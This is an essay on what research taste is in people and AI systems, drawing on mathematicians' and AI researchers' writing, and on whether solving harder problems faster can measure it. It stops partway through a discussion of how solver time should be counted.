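# Research taste in people and AI systems: what it is, and whether solving harder problems faster can measure it

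## What research taste means and why people want to measure it

Research taste is the ability to judge which problems, experiments and directions are worth pursuing before anyone knows how they will turn out. Suppose a doctoral student trains simulated robots to walk using reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, and has a year for one project. She could modify her field's standard learning algorithm. She would know within weeks whether the change helped, and even a small gain would probably get her a paper. Or she could build a better simulator for the robots to practise in. That would take most of the year to produce a first result, and the simulator might be too slow or too unrealistic for anyone to want it.

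She can't calculate which to pick. Arthur Allshire, whose advice appears in Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), thinks that much of reinforcement learning research goes into slight changes to algorithms, while the biggest improvements have come from better simulation. If he is right, the simulator was the better choice, at least on average. But he is judging with hindsight, and the student needs a way to choose well in advance.

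Olah, who studies what goes on inside neural networks, describes taste as roughly the ability to choose good problems to work on. Neel Nanda, who works in the same field, uses the word more broadly to mean the intuition and judgment that guide a researcher through any open-ended decision with no obvious way to find the right answer. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025), an early attempt to test taste in AI systems, adopts this broader definition almost word for word. By Nanda's definition, the student keeps using taste long after she has settled on the simulator. If a robot walks well in simulation but falls over in the laboratory, she has to decide whether the failure is a nuisance to patch or a finding worth studying, and then which experiment would show why it happens.

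The two definitions disagree about what counts as a test of taste. Suppose testers give a person a fixed problem and watch how well she investigates it. That is an incomplete test of taste on Nanda's definition, but it doesn't test taste at all on Olah's, which counts only the choice of problem, because the testers made that choice for her.

### Choosing the problem and choosing the experiments

Problem selection is the part of research taste used to decide what to work on. Experimental taste is the part used to decide which experiments to run on a given problem and what to conclude from them. Mahajan and colleagues similarly distinguish strategic taste, which they describe as picking the mountain, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to climb it.

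The line between strategic and experimental decisions is not always clear. Mahajan and colleagues count noticing an interesting anomaly as strategic, whereas Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, treat interpreting results as experimental. The robot that falls over in the laboratory could fit either category, because noticing that the failure is strange is part of interpreting an experiment, while deciding to spend the rest of the year on it amounts to choosing a new problem. Most decisions are easier to classify.

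Both parts of taste differ from capability, which is the ability to solve a problem or carry out a plan once someone has chosen it. Our student might be right about the simulator but too weak a programmer to build it. The reverse, an excellent programmer working on a dull project, is probably more common.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems can be good at one part of taste, designing studies, and poor at the other, choosing questions. For *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026), Andy Hall and Andy Myers, who study American politics with statistical methods, asked 19 AI models to propose studies in their field, each pairing an important question about cause and effect with a design that could answer it. Graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist, without knowing which was which. They preferred the designs of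 almost all the models released in 2026 to Snyder's, but mostly did not think the models had picked better questions. The finding about questions is less certain, because the human graders showed no consistent agreement about which questions were good. The models may have lacked taste in questions, or there may have been no stable standard for them to meet.

### Why taste is slow to learn

Olah argues that taste is hard to develop because finding out whether an idea was any good often takes months of work, so a researcher gets feedback on her taste only a few times a year. Nanda gives much the same reason, and adds that the delay depends on the decision. A single experiment may give results in hours or days, but it may take months or years to learn whether a whole project was a good choice. He therefore expects people to get better at designing experiments much sooner than they get better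 at choosing problems.

Ten years of a researcher's project choices can't reliably distinguish modest but real taste from none. Suppose she finishes three projects a year and, generously, always finds out whether she picked the better of two candidate projects. If her taste is good enough to be right 60% of the time, she will get about 18 of her 30 choices right. Someone tossing a coin would have about an 18% chance of doing at least that well.

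Real choices of project are also harder to judge than this. A project can fail because it was a bad idea, because the researcher carried it out badly, or because she was unlucky. And she almost never learns what the project she turned down would have produced.

Most of Olah's exercises are ways to get around the shortage of feedback. One is to write down a list of ideas, have a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the disagreements. Another is to watch what happens when other people try ideas the researcher also had, which is possible because a researcher who brainstorms seriously has tens or hundreds of ideas for each one she tries. Olah concedes that this feedback is worse than feedback from doing the project, but researchers can get orders of magnitude more of it.

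The mentor's rating is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what one wants to know, and it can mislead. Christian Szegedy, another of the researchers whose comments Olah collected, says that most of his research errors came from listening to the criticisms of mentors he respected, and that most of his best work was on ideas that everybody at first called useless or uninteresting. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, meaning that the people who ignored their mentors and were wrong aren't around to give advice. Both points seem partly right. A mentor's opinion is evidence about an idea, but it is weaker evidence the further the idea departs from what the mentor already believes.

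### Testing taste in AI systems

Tests of taste face the same shortage of verdicts whether the subject is a person or a machine. In recent work, the subject is usually a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, so it can answer questions and write code. Developers turn a language model into an AI agent by letting it run programs, read the output and decide what to do next, sometimes for hours, without a person approving each step.

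A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. In SWE-bench, for example, a model gets the code of a real software project and a real bug report, and it solves the task if its fix passes the project's own tests. A score often means little without a human baseline, which is how well people do on the same task. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. As a human baseline, a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

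Anthropic sets both the goal and the measure of success in that test, so a high score is no evidence about problem selection. It may be some evidence about experimental taste, since the model has to decide which changes to try, but a model could also do well by programming quickly and trying many changes. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the quality it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles from leading conferences, warns that where construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. Roughly half of the benchmarks it covers test abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear and uncontested definition of them. Taste is at least as abstract, and the definitions in use already differ. For example, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026)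 even includes the judgment of what to read.

Tests of research taste also differ in whether the outcome already exists. A retrospective test uses existing outcomes and hides them from the judge. One might take two papers from 2024, remove the citation counts and ask which paper other researchers went on to cite more. This is quick and takes little work, but a language model may have learned the answer from its training text, and the sample leaves out projects that failed so badly that nobody wrote them up. In a prospective test, the judge assesses research whose outcome doesn't exist yet. A model can't have memorised the answer, but somebody has to do the research to find it.

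Jaffe and Sherburn say that most tests devoted to research judgment have been retrospective. *TASTE* (2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, is prospective, but it scores a model's choices between research proposals against human researchers' preferences, which are a proxy for how the research would have gone. Jaffe and Sherburn's own benchmark gets real outcomes by using problems on which experiments finish quickly, and measures how much computing time a model's choice of experiments saves. This approach is feasible for experimental taste, but it is much harder to see how anyone could apply it to problem selection, because it may take years to find out whether a problem was a good choice.

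### Why it matters now

For most of the history of science, there was little practical need to measure taste separately, because the person who chose the problem usually also did the work or supervised the people who did. AI has begun to separate choosing problems from doing the work. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

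AI agents can already design research experiments as well as write code. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, a group of agents worked on an open question in AI safety: roughly, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The experiment measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, though the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

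So experimental taste no longer comes only from people, and problem selection looks like most of what still does. Anthropic names "research taste and judgment" as an area where people still have the advantage, for now. OpenAI likewise reports that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. It also finds that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produce, but I would not rely on that figure, because a one-paragraph decision about what to work on can lead to thousands of lines of code.

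People disagree about how much the remaining human part matters. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and rarely from flashes of insight, so research would keep accelerating even if Claude never acquired good taste. But experiments still use computing time even when they take almost no human time, so a laboratory whose agents can run any experiment still has to choose which ones to run. A bad choice also wastes more when more agents are waiting for instructions.

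Outsiders have little evidence for judging any of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluation group METR relied on most in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Forecasters mostly extend trends in things that are easy to measure, but Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) points out that what people directly care about is how close AI is to doing AI research itself. A good public measure of taste would provide some of the missing evidence.

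The simplest proposal is to judge taste by who solves harder problems faster. Does that proposal, or any benchmark now in use, measure judgment about which research is worth doing, or mainly the ability to do it?

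## What good taste is supposed to get right

A test can measure taste only if people with good taste get something right more often than other people do. Suppose the robotics student decides to build her simulator. One colleague might call that good taste if she gets it working within the year. Another might wait to see whether anybody else uses it. A third might admire the design whatever comes of it. A fourth might doubt that there is anything to get right beyond what roboticists decide to care about.

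Researchers have defended versions of all four answers, and each answer leads to a different test. Mathematicians have written the most about the question, probably because pure mathematicians have no experiments to show them when they are wasting their time.

### Choosing problems that someone can solve

In *Two rules for good research taste*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso gives the simplest answer, which is that a researcher with ideal taste would pick exactly the problems that people can solve and the approaches that will work. His main example is his own mistake of spending years of his doctorate on Bayesian machine learning, a family of methods in which a program tracks its uncertainty instead of settling on a single best guess. The theory attracted him partly because it was hard. He thought that mastering mathematics he could barely follow would give him access to truths that few others could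 reach. Once he had mastered it, he understood why the methods would never work.

He doesn't seem to have lacked capability. By the end he could produce new methods almost mechanically by recombining old ones, and he drafted a paper on one that was much faster and more precise than the usual approach to a narrow task. What he got wrong was the direction. (The mistake is easier to sympathise with given what he could see at the start. The one successful algorithm of a kind he cared about owed its success to the way it handled uncertainty, and this turned out to be more or less a one-off.)

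Richard Hamming, a mathematician, made a related point in his 1986 talk *You and Your Research*, after thirty years at Bell Laboratories. He said that time travel, teleportation and antigravity would have enormous consequences but weren't important problems, because nobody had an attack on them, meaning a plausible way to begin. Hamming cared about consequences too, since he annoyed the chemists at lunch by asking why they weren't working on the important problems of their field. So he probably meant that a problem's consequences only start to count once someone has an attack.

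Judging taste only by whether someone picks solvable problems rewards timidity. If our student only picks problems she can finish in an afternoon, she will never be wrong about what she can solve. The obvious fix is to also count the problems she passed over, so that she loses credit when someone else solves a problem she called hopeless, using tools she also had. This fits Hamming's description of great scientists. He thought they keep in mind ten or twenty important problems they don't yet know how to attack, and drop everything else when they find a way to attack one. But these scientists also have to know which problems are important, and they can't learn that from knowing which are solvable.

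If taste is about solvability, evidence of bad taste would be a series of failures in which the researcher did competent work and could have seen at the start why it would fail. But that judgment depends heavily on when it is made. In 1953 Klaus Roth proved that any set containing a fixed share of the whole numbers, however small, must contain three evenly spaced members, such as 5, 11 and 17. Terence Tao recounts in *What is good mathematics?* (2007) that Roth and many others then tried for years to extend his method to longer evenly spaced sequences, without full success. By the 1980s, one could reasonably have said that they had picked the wrong approach. Timothy Gowers then made it work in papers published in 1998 and 2001. So a claim that an approach will work is incomplete unless it specifies who will make it work and by when.

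Rules of thumb about solvability can also exclude valuable work. Garriga-Alonso distrusts results that appear only in the limit of infinitely large systems, because real systems are finite. He concedes that this rule counts against the study of infinitely wide neural networks, which he calls the most successful theory of deep learning. Someone who followed the rule strictly would have avoided many dead ends but also missed this theory.

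### Choosing problems that lead somewhere

One way to judge which solvable problems matter is by what they lead to. Brett Wick (2026), in *What a Chess Engine Knows About Taste*, defines mathematical taste as a learned, partly tacit model that predicts which problems, definitions and directions will be fruitful, meaning that they will generate more mathematics, connect different areas and last. People who have this model can't fully put it into words, which he thinks is why students have always had to learn it by working alongside someone with good taste.

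He lists five features that recur in work that generations of mathematicians have admired. Such work explains several things that had seemed separate (unification), and its definitions seem inevitable in hindsight (inevitability). It raises more questions than it settles (generativity), draws a great deal from a simple idea (economy), and proves useful in other areas (transfer). Descartes' coordinates, which Tao discusses in Quanta Magazine's *What Makes for ‘Good’ Mathematics?*, arguably have all five. The ancient Greeks treated geometry and the study of numbers as almost unrelated. After Descartes, a circle could be written as an equation such as x² + y² = 1, and mathematicians could use algebra to solve problems about shapes, or geometry to solve problems in algebra.

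Wick thinks a reader can identify all of these features in a text. That seems right for unification and economy, which are properties of the text itself, but too optimistic for generativity and transfer. When a paper first appears, nobody has yet asked the questions it will raise or applied its idea in another field, so a reader who claims to see those two features in it is predicting outcomes.

He also separates an objective layer of taste from a personal one. Almost any judge would prefer a definition that unifies three phenomena to one that doesn't, whereas his own refusal to work in certain fashionable areas is personal. He thinks the personal layer includes the deepest form of taste, which is the confidence to turn down a fashionable direction when one disagrees with it, and that no one can teach this directly. If he is right, a test that rewards agreement with experts would penalise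 some of the best taste. But confidence alone can't be enough, because plenty of people turn down fashionable directions out of stubbornness.

His evidence that taste is a kind of prediction comes from chess. He argues that strong players win by quickly seeing which few moves deserve calculation, not by calculating more. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, revived sacrifices that human players had long dismissed as unsound, and top players revised their judgment after studying its games. So at least in chess, a machine has acquired something like taste. Research differs greatly from chess, though, because a chess game always ends in a result, usually within hours. AlphaZero learned from the results of millions of games during training, whereas a mathematician who backs a new definition may wait decades to find out whether it was a good one.

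In the comments on Peter Woit's blog post *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* (2022), Peter Shor, who discovered the quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers, suggested a more concrete sign of taste. He finds it remarkable when an existing theorem in one branch of mathematics turns out to be exactly the tool another branch needs, and his gut feeling is that this happens because the people in the first branch had good taste. He calls such connections almost the only sure sign he can think of that a direction was worthwhile, but he accepts that some worthwhile directions never lead to any. Finding a connection would therefore be much stronger evidence of good taste than the lack of one would be of bad taste.

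Research around Roth's theorem produced several connections of this kind. Paul Erdős and Pál Turán conjectured in 1936 that a set with a fixed share of the whole numbers must contain evenly spaced runs of every length, and Endre Szemerédi proved it in 1975. According to Tao, Szemerédi's proof introduced a result about very large networks that researchers have since used throughout graph theory and in computer science. Hillel Furstenberg then found a different proof using ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of changing systems, and his method led to theorems that nobody could prove by elementary means as of 2007.

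When Tao and Ben Green later proved that the prime numbers also contain evenly spaced runs of every length, they needed a construction that Daniel Goldston and Cem Yıldırım had recently worked out almost exactly while studying the gaps between primes. Goldston and Yıldırım had to retract their paper because of an unrelated error, and they repaired the argument later. The paper initially failed to solve its own problem, but it was still fruitful because Tao and Green could use the construction.

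Steven Strogatz, who interviewed Tao for Quanta Magazine, says the idea sounds almost circular, because it defines good mathematics as mathematics that connects to other good mathematics. If each result is good only because of the next one, it is hard to see where the value comes from. One reply is that the chain of results often ends in something people wanted for other reasons. For example, mathematicians developed Riemannian geometry, the study of curved space, as pure theory, and Einstein later needed it for general relativity.

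Popularity is a worse problem for anyone who wants to measure fruitfulness. If a famous mathematician recommends a direction, hundreds of people may write hundreds of papers on it, and it will look fruitful to outsiders even if it was no better than the alternatives. Shor's sign is somewhat resistant to this, since researchers in another field have little reason to borrow a theorem just because it is fashionable in its own field. But a crowded field also produces more theorems, which makes it more likely that someone elsewhere will find one useful.

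To show that someone has bad taste in this sense, then, we would need to know that her ideas led nowhere even after capable people gave them a proper try, and that ideas she turned down did better. We would also want many such cases.

### Beauty, and the many kinds of good work

Henri Poincaré argued in *L'Invention Mathématique* (1908) that a mathematician working on a problem chooses among ideas largely by a sense of beauty, and largely without knowing it. She doesn't usually try to estimate how much research an idea will lead to. Poincaré wrote that anyone can make new combinations of known mathematical objects, but almost all of them are useless, so inventing consists in choosing. Yet inventors don't seem to go through the useless combinations and reject them, because most of those never come to mind. He compared the inventor to an examiner who only meets candidates who have passed an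 earlier exam.

He thought that the unconscious mind blindly makes a great many combinations of ideas, and that a mathematician becomes aware only of those that appeal to her sense of elegance. This filter works because the elegant combinations are also the useful ones. When the parts of an idea fit together well, the mind can take in the whole without losing the details, which helps it foresee a general law.

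Poincaré had his own work in mind. He spent fifteen days trying to prove that a certain class of functions couldn't exist. Then one night black coffee kept him awake, many ideas came to him, and by morning he had shown that such functions do exist. Some time later, as he stepped onto an omnibus in Coutances, he realized that the transformations he had used to define them were identical to those of non-Euclidean geometry. Nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have led up to this. He felt certain at once, carried on with a conversation, and checked the idea when he got home.

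Poincaré is describing only his own mind, although he says that most of the mathematicians who answered a journal's survey confirmed his conclusions. His account also concerns the choice of ideas within a problem he had already taken up, which counts as taste on Nanda's definition but not on Olah's. Poincaré also believed that people are either born with this sense or never get it. Seymour Papert (1978), in *The Mathematical Unconscious*, treats that as a separate issue, and rightly, because the filter would work just as well in someone who acquired it through training.

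Poincaré noticed that when one of his sudden certainties turned out to be false, it was almost always an idea that would have been elegant if true. Elegance gets an idea noticed, but someone still has to check whether it is correct. A proof settles that in mathematics, but in machine learning the question is usually whether a program performs better, and the elegance of the equations behind it may have little to do with the answer. Garriga-Alonso blames his lost years on this attraction to elegance, and the subtitle of his essay is a warning against methods with attractive equations.

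Even in mathematics, where results can be proved, a whole field can produce work that is elegant, correct and of no great interest. John von Neumann warned in 1947, in a passage Woit quotes, that as a subject moves further from its source in experience, it may follow the line of least resistance and divide into "a multitude of insignificant branches". Woit thinks this has happened to string theory in physics.

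Milena Ivanova (2016), in *Poincaré's Aesthetics of Science*, shows that Poincaré valued simplicity and unity because he linked them to the aim of science, which for him was to understand how phenomena relate, so he didn't prize elegance for its own sake. That link doesn't help much in practice, because mathematicians in a drifting field presumably also feel that they are gaining understanding. Von Neumann thought a subject could stay healthy if it had related subjects that were closer to experience, or if people with exceptionally well-developed taste were guiding it, but the second condition doesn't help someone who is trying to find out who has good taste.

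Tao lists 21 qualities that make mathematics good, and beauty is just one of them. Others include solving a major problem, explaining known results clearly, finding a lemma that people will use repeatedly, and setting out a long-range programme of conjectures. He also lists taste, meaning the choice of a research goal that is interesting in itself and bears on important questions. He sees no obvious way to rank all mathematics from worse to better, and no general agreement about how much each quality should count. He thinks this variety is healthy. One field may need solutions to pressing problems, while another has plenty of results and needs a theory to organise them.

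In his history of Szemerédi's theorem, Tao credits Erdős and Turán with taste for pursuing a question that they couldn't answer and that stayed open for almost forty years. He also credits Furstenberg with taste for seeking a radically different proof of the theorem after Szemerédi had already proved it. Neither choice looks like solving a harder problem than other people, or solving it sooner.

If mathematics can be good in 21 ways, almost any project will be good in some way, and it is hard to say that anyone has bad taste. Tao argues that good mathematics of one kind tends to lead to good mathematics of other kinds, and he tentatively conjectures that a single notion of quality lies behind them all. He put this more strongly in the interview with Quanta Magazine, saying that people who pursue beauty, technical power or applications eventually arrive at the same good mathematics, though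 it may take time and only happens in healthy fields. He may well be right, but a case study of Szemerédi's theorem is limited evidence, because the theorem is a celebrated success and we can't tell from its history how often equally elegant work led nowhere.

In Tao's view, the clearest sign of bad taste would be repeatedly choosing projects that are worse in every respect than the available alternatives. This is presumably fairly rare, because even a dull project is usually safe, or at least teaches the researcher a technique. Bad taste may be easier to see in a whole field. Tao imagines one whose researchers revere classical results and keep finding shorter and more elegant proofs of them, but never get beyond the classical literature.

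### Deciding what is interesting

A mathematician can be wrong about what she can solve, what will be fruitful and, if Tao is right about convergence, even what is beautiful. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Mark Braverman (2026) argues, by contrast, that part of a mathematician's job is to decide which questions are interesting. He published this in December 2026, after AI had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis and other problems of similar stature.

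Braverman starts from the observation that logic gives no reason to rank one true theorem above another. Most theorems also have no direct practical use, so their significance comes from the value people assign them. For decades mathematicians could avoid thinking about this, because anyone who proved a famously hard theorem rarely had to explain why it mattered. Now that machines can prove hard theorems on demand, difficulty no longer stands in for importance, and the community has to decide openly what counts as good research. Outsiders may accuse it of moving the goalposts, and Braverman agrees that moving them is the job. If someone invented alchemy at noon, he writes, nobody would blame appraisers for the collapse in the value of gold by dinner. He thinks AI can help people explore and evaluate questions but can't decide what matters to us.

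The comparison with gold supports only part of this. If alchemy worked, gold would lose the part of its price that comes from scarcity, but it would still conduct electricity as well as before. Similarly, if proofs become easy to produce, mathematicians may get less credit for a theorem, but that won't change whether researchers in another field need it. People decide what to reward and enjoy, but it doesn't follow that they decide what will turn out to be fruitful.

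Braverman's view fits best where the community's own customs create the value. In *Only Anatevka*, Ethan Sussman (2026) discusses a petition warning that mathematicians may be forced to abandon a project when an AI system proves the same result, even if their own approach might bring extra insight. Sussman asks who is forcing them. Nothing in mathematics makes a second proof worthless, as Furstenberg's proof shows. Sussman argues that mathematicians say they value understanding but have set up incentives that don't match, and that they are responsible for fixing this.

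If mathematicians decide what is interesting, they might favour whatever keeps them employed. András Juhász raises a similar worry in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He admits that mathematicians, himself included, fear for their jobs, but he argues against preserving unsolved problems merely to protect a familiar way of working. He thinks the goal should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whether people, AI systems or both make the discoveries.

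Braverman has a partial answer. He doesn't want any one faction to settle the matter, and expects people who care most about understanding, competition, joy, education or applications to argue it out. He also says the community is a credible reference point only while plenty of its members are actively doing mathematics. Open argument should make a self-serving decision less likely, but the community as a whole could still be judged wrong only by its own standard.

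So the best evidence that a community has bad taste would be a mismatch between what it says it values and what it rewards, like the one Sussman describes. In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026) proposes reducing this mismatch by giving new and compelling explanations the sort of academic credit that new proofs have historically earned. For an individual, bad taste would have to mean something like choosing questions that neither she, on reflection, nor anyone else cares about.

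That fits badly with Szegedy's report that everybody at first dismissed the ideas behind most of his best work. If the community decides what is interesting, his taste was bad until other people changed their minds, and then it became good without his changing anything. (Braverman speaks of individual as well as collective agency, so he might say that Szegedy's own decision was enough.) It seems more natural to say that Szegedy was right all along, which is only possible if some ideas are interesting whether or not anyone has decided that they are.

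### Which of these could become a single score

Solvability is the easiest part of taste to turn into a number. A researcher can estimate how likely a particular team is to solve a particular problem by a particular date, and the estimate can later be compared with the result. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose a supervisor gives each of ten student projects a 90% chance and four succeed. Her score is 0.49. A colleague who gives every project 40% scores 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50% each time. To do much better, he would need to tell which four projects were going to succeed, and that is the skill that looks like taste.

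The forecasts should be about other people's projects. If the supervisor forecasts her own, she can make an optimistic forecast come true by working quickly and skilfully, and her score will reflect her capability as well as her judgment.

Fruitfulness can also be scored, but only after a long time. In 1946, ten years after Erdős and Turán published their conjectures, the only progress had been a series of counterexamples, the latest of which had just ruled out the most ambitious conjecture. At that point the problem would have looked like a poor choice. It would have looked like a good one after forty years and an excellent one after seventy, by which time Green and Tao had settled the case of the primes. An earlier score requires a proxy, such as citations or a panel's ratings of Wick's five features, and evidence that the proxy predicts what happens decades later.

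If work can be good in many ways, graders have to agree on how to weight them before they can give it a single score. Suppose they mark two papers out of ten. One gets 9 for usefulness and 3 for elegance, and the other gets 5 and 8. If both qualities count equally, the elegant paper wins by 6.5 to 6. If usefulness counts double, the useful paper wins by 7 to 6. So graders can agree on every mark and still disagree about which paper is better. Tao thinks the right priorities depend on the state of a field. If so, one set of weights for all of mathematics would be wrong in some places. He credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with the alternative of awarding separate prizes for exposition, creativity and so on, instead of using a single scale. If Tao is right that the different qualities eventually converge, the weights matter less in the long run, but graders would then have to wait as long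 for a score as they would to measure fruitfulness.

If Braverman is right, there is hardly anything to score. Testers could count how often an AI system correctly predicts which questions mathematicians will find interesting, but that would measure how well it knows their preferences, which they are free to change. If its score fell from one year to the next, the system's judgment might have worsened, or mathematicians might have changed their minds.

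Judging taste by who solves harder problems faster fits best with the view that taste is for picking solvable problems, since solving hard problems quickly is some evidence of having known which ones could be solved and by what approach. It fits less well with the other views of what taste is for. One of the unhealthy fields that Tao imagines consists mainly of people using ad hoc methods to solve unrelated problems with no common purpose. Those people could still be solving very hard problems very quickly.

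## Measuring taste by how hard the solved problems are and how fast they fall

The speed-and-difficulty measure scores the taste of a person or an AI system by how hard the problems they solve are and how quickly they solve them. Nobody seems to have defended it at length, but many people hold parts of the argument for it, which is roughly utilitarian. A reconstruction would go like this:

1. Taste matters only for what it yields.
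2. Better choices yield more solved problems, or harder ones, per unit of time.
3. Other people can observe how hard a problem was and how long the solver took.
4. So difficulty and speed together measure taste.

*You can't skip exploration* comes close to the first premise. It compares research taste to a taste for any other activity that tends to turn out well, except that the good outcome is useful information. The second premise resembles thesephist's hope, in *AI systems with research taste* (2025), that an AI system with good taste in questions would help people advance the frontier of unsolved problems as efficiently as possible. *TastyBench* likewise treats taste as multiplying what a laboratory gets from its computing time. Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark is the closest to a working version of the measure. It scores experimental taste by how little computing a researcher needs on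 a fixed problem, but they don't offer it as a measure of problem selection.

Mathematicians have long judged one another by a rough version of this measure. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes their unwritten rules, under which definitions earn no credit and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. He dislikes these rules but thinks they kept the discipline healthy. People could rarely solve a big conjecture without first inventing new concepts, so a solution was good evidence of an original idea. He thinks this is no longer true, because AI can now produce the proof without the concepts.

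AI companies may be about to use the same kind of evidence for their own systems. In October 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026) posted a passage from an essay predicting that OpenAI would try to show signs of taste by giving a model one problem from a mathematician's research area and letting it find and work through all the related ones. This is a second-hand account of a company's plans, so it may be wrong. Finding the related problems would take some judgment, but a system that tries to solve all of them hasn't had to choose between them.

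### How hard was the problem?

Every way of measuring difficulty has a serious fault, so the third premise is less safe than it sounds. One way is to time skilled people. Live Science's *AI can handle tasks twice as complex every few months* describes how METR did this for tasks ranging from looking up a fact to programming jobs that take experts hours. METR then found the task length at which each AI model succeeds half the time. This works when people can finish the task, but for problems no one has solved, the human time has to be a guess. The method also treats long tasks as hard, though checking ten thousand cases by hand might take a month without being difficult.

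A problem's difficulty may also depend on who is solving it. Timothy Gowers has proposed that as problems get harder, the time an AI system needs grows much more rapidly than the time a research mathematician needs. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) sets out to test this with an online collection of mathematical programming puzzles, because the site publishes the fastest human times for each puzzle and another project has recorded repeated AI attempts. (The human times run from the moment a puzzle appears, so they partly depend on who was at a computer.)

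If Gowers is right, scores based on human time would be misleading even for a machine that is always faster than people. Suppose a mathematician needs one hour for an easy problem and ten hours for a hard one, while a machine needs one minute and one hour. Dividing the human's time by the machine's gives scores of 60 on the easy problem and 10 on the hard one. The machine's taste would seem six times worse on the hard problem, though only the difficulty changed.

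One could try to correct for this by working out which kinds of problem suit machines. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, looked for a crisp classification in August and didn't find one, but he noticed that almost all of the most famous problems AI had solved were solved by finding counterexamples. In October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that only 78 of the results were counterexamples. These observations are compatible, since Gowers was describing only the most famous problems and Leech and colleagues counted the whole release. Still, a correction based on the August pattern could have been badly wrong two months later.

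Another way to measure difficulty is to count the years a problem has stayed open, which is popular because anyone can look up a date. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) lists recent AI results this way, giving about 80 years for the unit distance conjecture in geometry and about 30 for the construction of a non-sofic group. Willison (2026) notes in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that, for an earlier announcement, OpenAI chose ten problems whose main result had seen no progress for at least a decade.

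But a problem can stay open because it is hard or because hardly anyone has tried it. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark that asks AI models to prove open conjectures, acknowledges that current data can't reliably show how much mathematical interest those conjectures have received. A conjecture that has been open for forty years may therefore never have been seriously attempted.

A problem listed as open may already have been solved. On Thomas Bloom's online index of problems posed by Paul Erdős, "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report published solutions to ten problems that the index hadn't marked as solved. If difficulty were judged by how long a problem had been open, anyone who solved one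 of these again would have received credit for decades during which a solution may already have existed.

Surveys of AI results can have the same trouble. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) identifies 717 records of named open problems in papers that made substantive use of AI. The oldest problem it lists as fully resolved is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, proposed in 1913. Trygve Nagell proved it in 1948, so the AI system presumably helped with a new proof or a computer-checked one. If difficulty were measured by the time since a problem was proposed, this would be the hardest of the fully resolved problems. The 36 records of problems first posed in 2026 would count as easy, however hard the problems were.

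The remaining option is to measure a problem's difficulty by the share of solvers who fail, which at least requires that somebody has tried it. But mathematicians rarely announce their failures. *OEIS Open* also complains that reports of AI solving open problems usually don't disclose all the problems attempted, so outsiders don't know the success rate or the average cost. Willison makes the same complaint about OpenAI's ten problems.

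The failure rate also depends on who tries. Suppose 90 of 100 undergraduates fail at one problem, while 3 of 5 specialists fail at another. The failure rates are 90% and 60%, but the second problem is almost certainly harder. If everybody fails, the problem may be impossible. FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of about fifty unsolved problems, estimates that 10–40% of them can't be solved.

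Revising a problem's difficulty after seeing who solved it would also bias the measure. Freedman (2026), in *Mathematicians*, advises his colleagues that if AI solves their problem outright, the problem "was not hard enough". This is sensible advice about what to work on next, but if it were used to measure difficulty, no AI system could ever count as having solved a hard problem.

### How long did the solver take?

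Measuring speed requires deciding which time to count, even though time seems easier to observe than difficulty. The results in OpenAI's October release took about three hours of computing each on average, according to Leech and colleagues. But OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and got 372 results. If the failed attempts also took three hours each, the model used about 12,000 hours in total, or about 32 hours per result. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as full solutions, and counting only those raises the figure to about 51 hours. All three figures are reasonable measures of the model's speed, and the largest is seventeen times the smallest.

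A measure of taste should include failures in the total, because a solver who spends nine-tenths of her time on problems she can't solve is choosing badly, and a figure based only on successes would hide that. The three-hour average also leaves out one of the biggest results, about where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie. That result didn't come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it needed far more computing.

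It is also unclear when timing should start. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a task by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data. If timing starts when the problem arrives, a system that solves it in an hour after months of training on similar problems looks much better than one that takes a day without such training.

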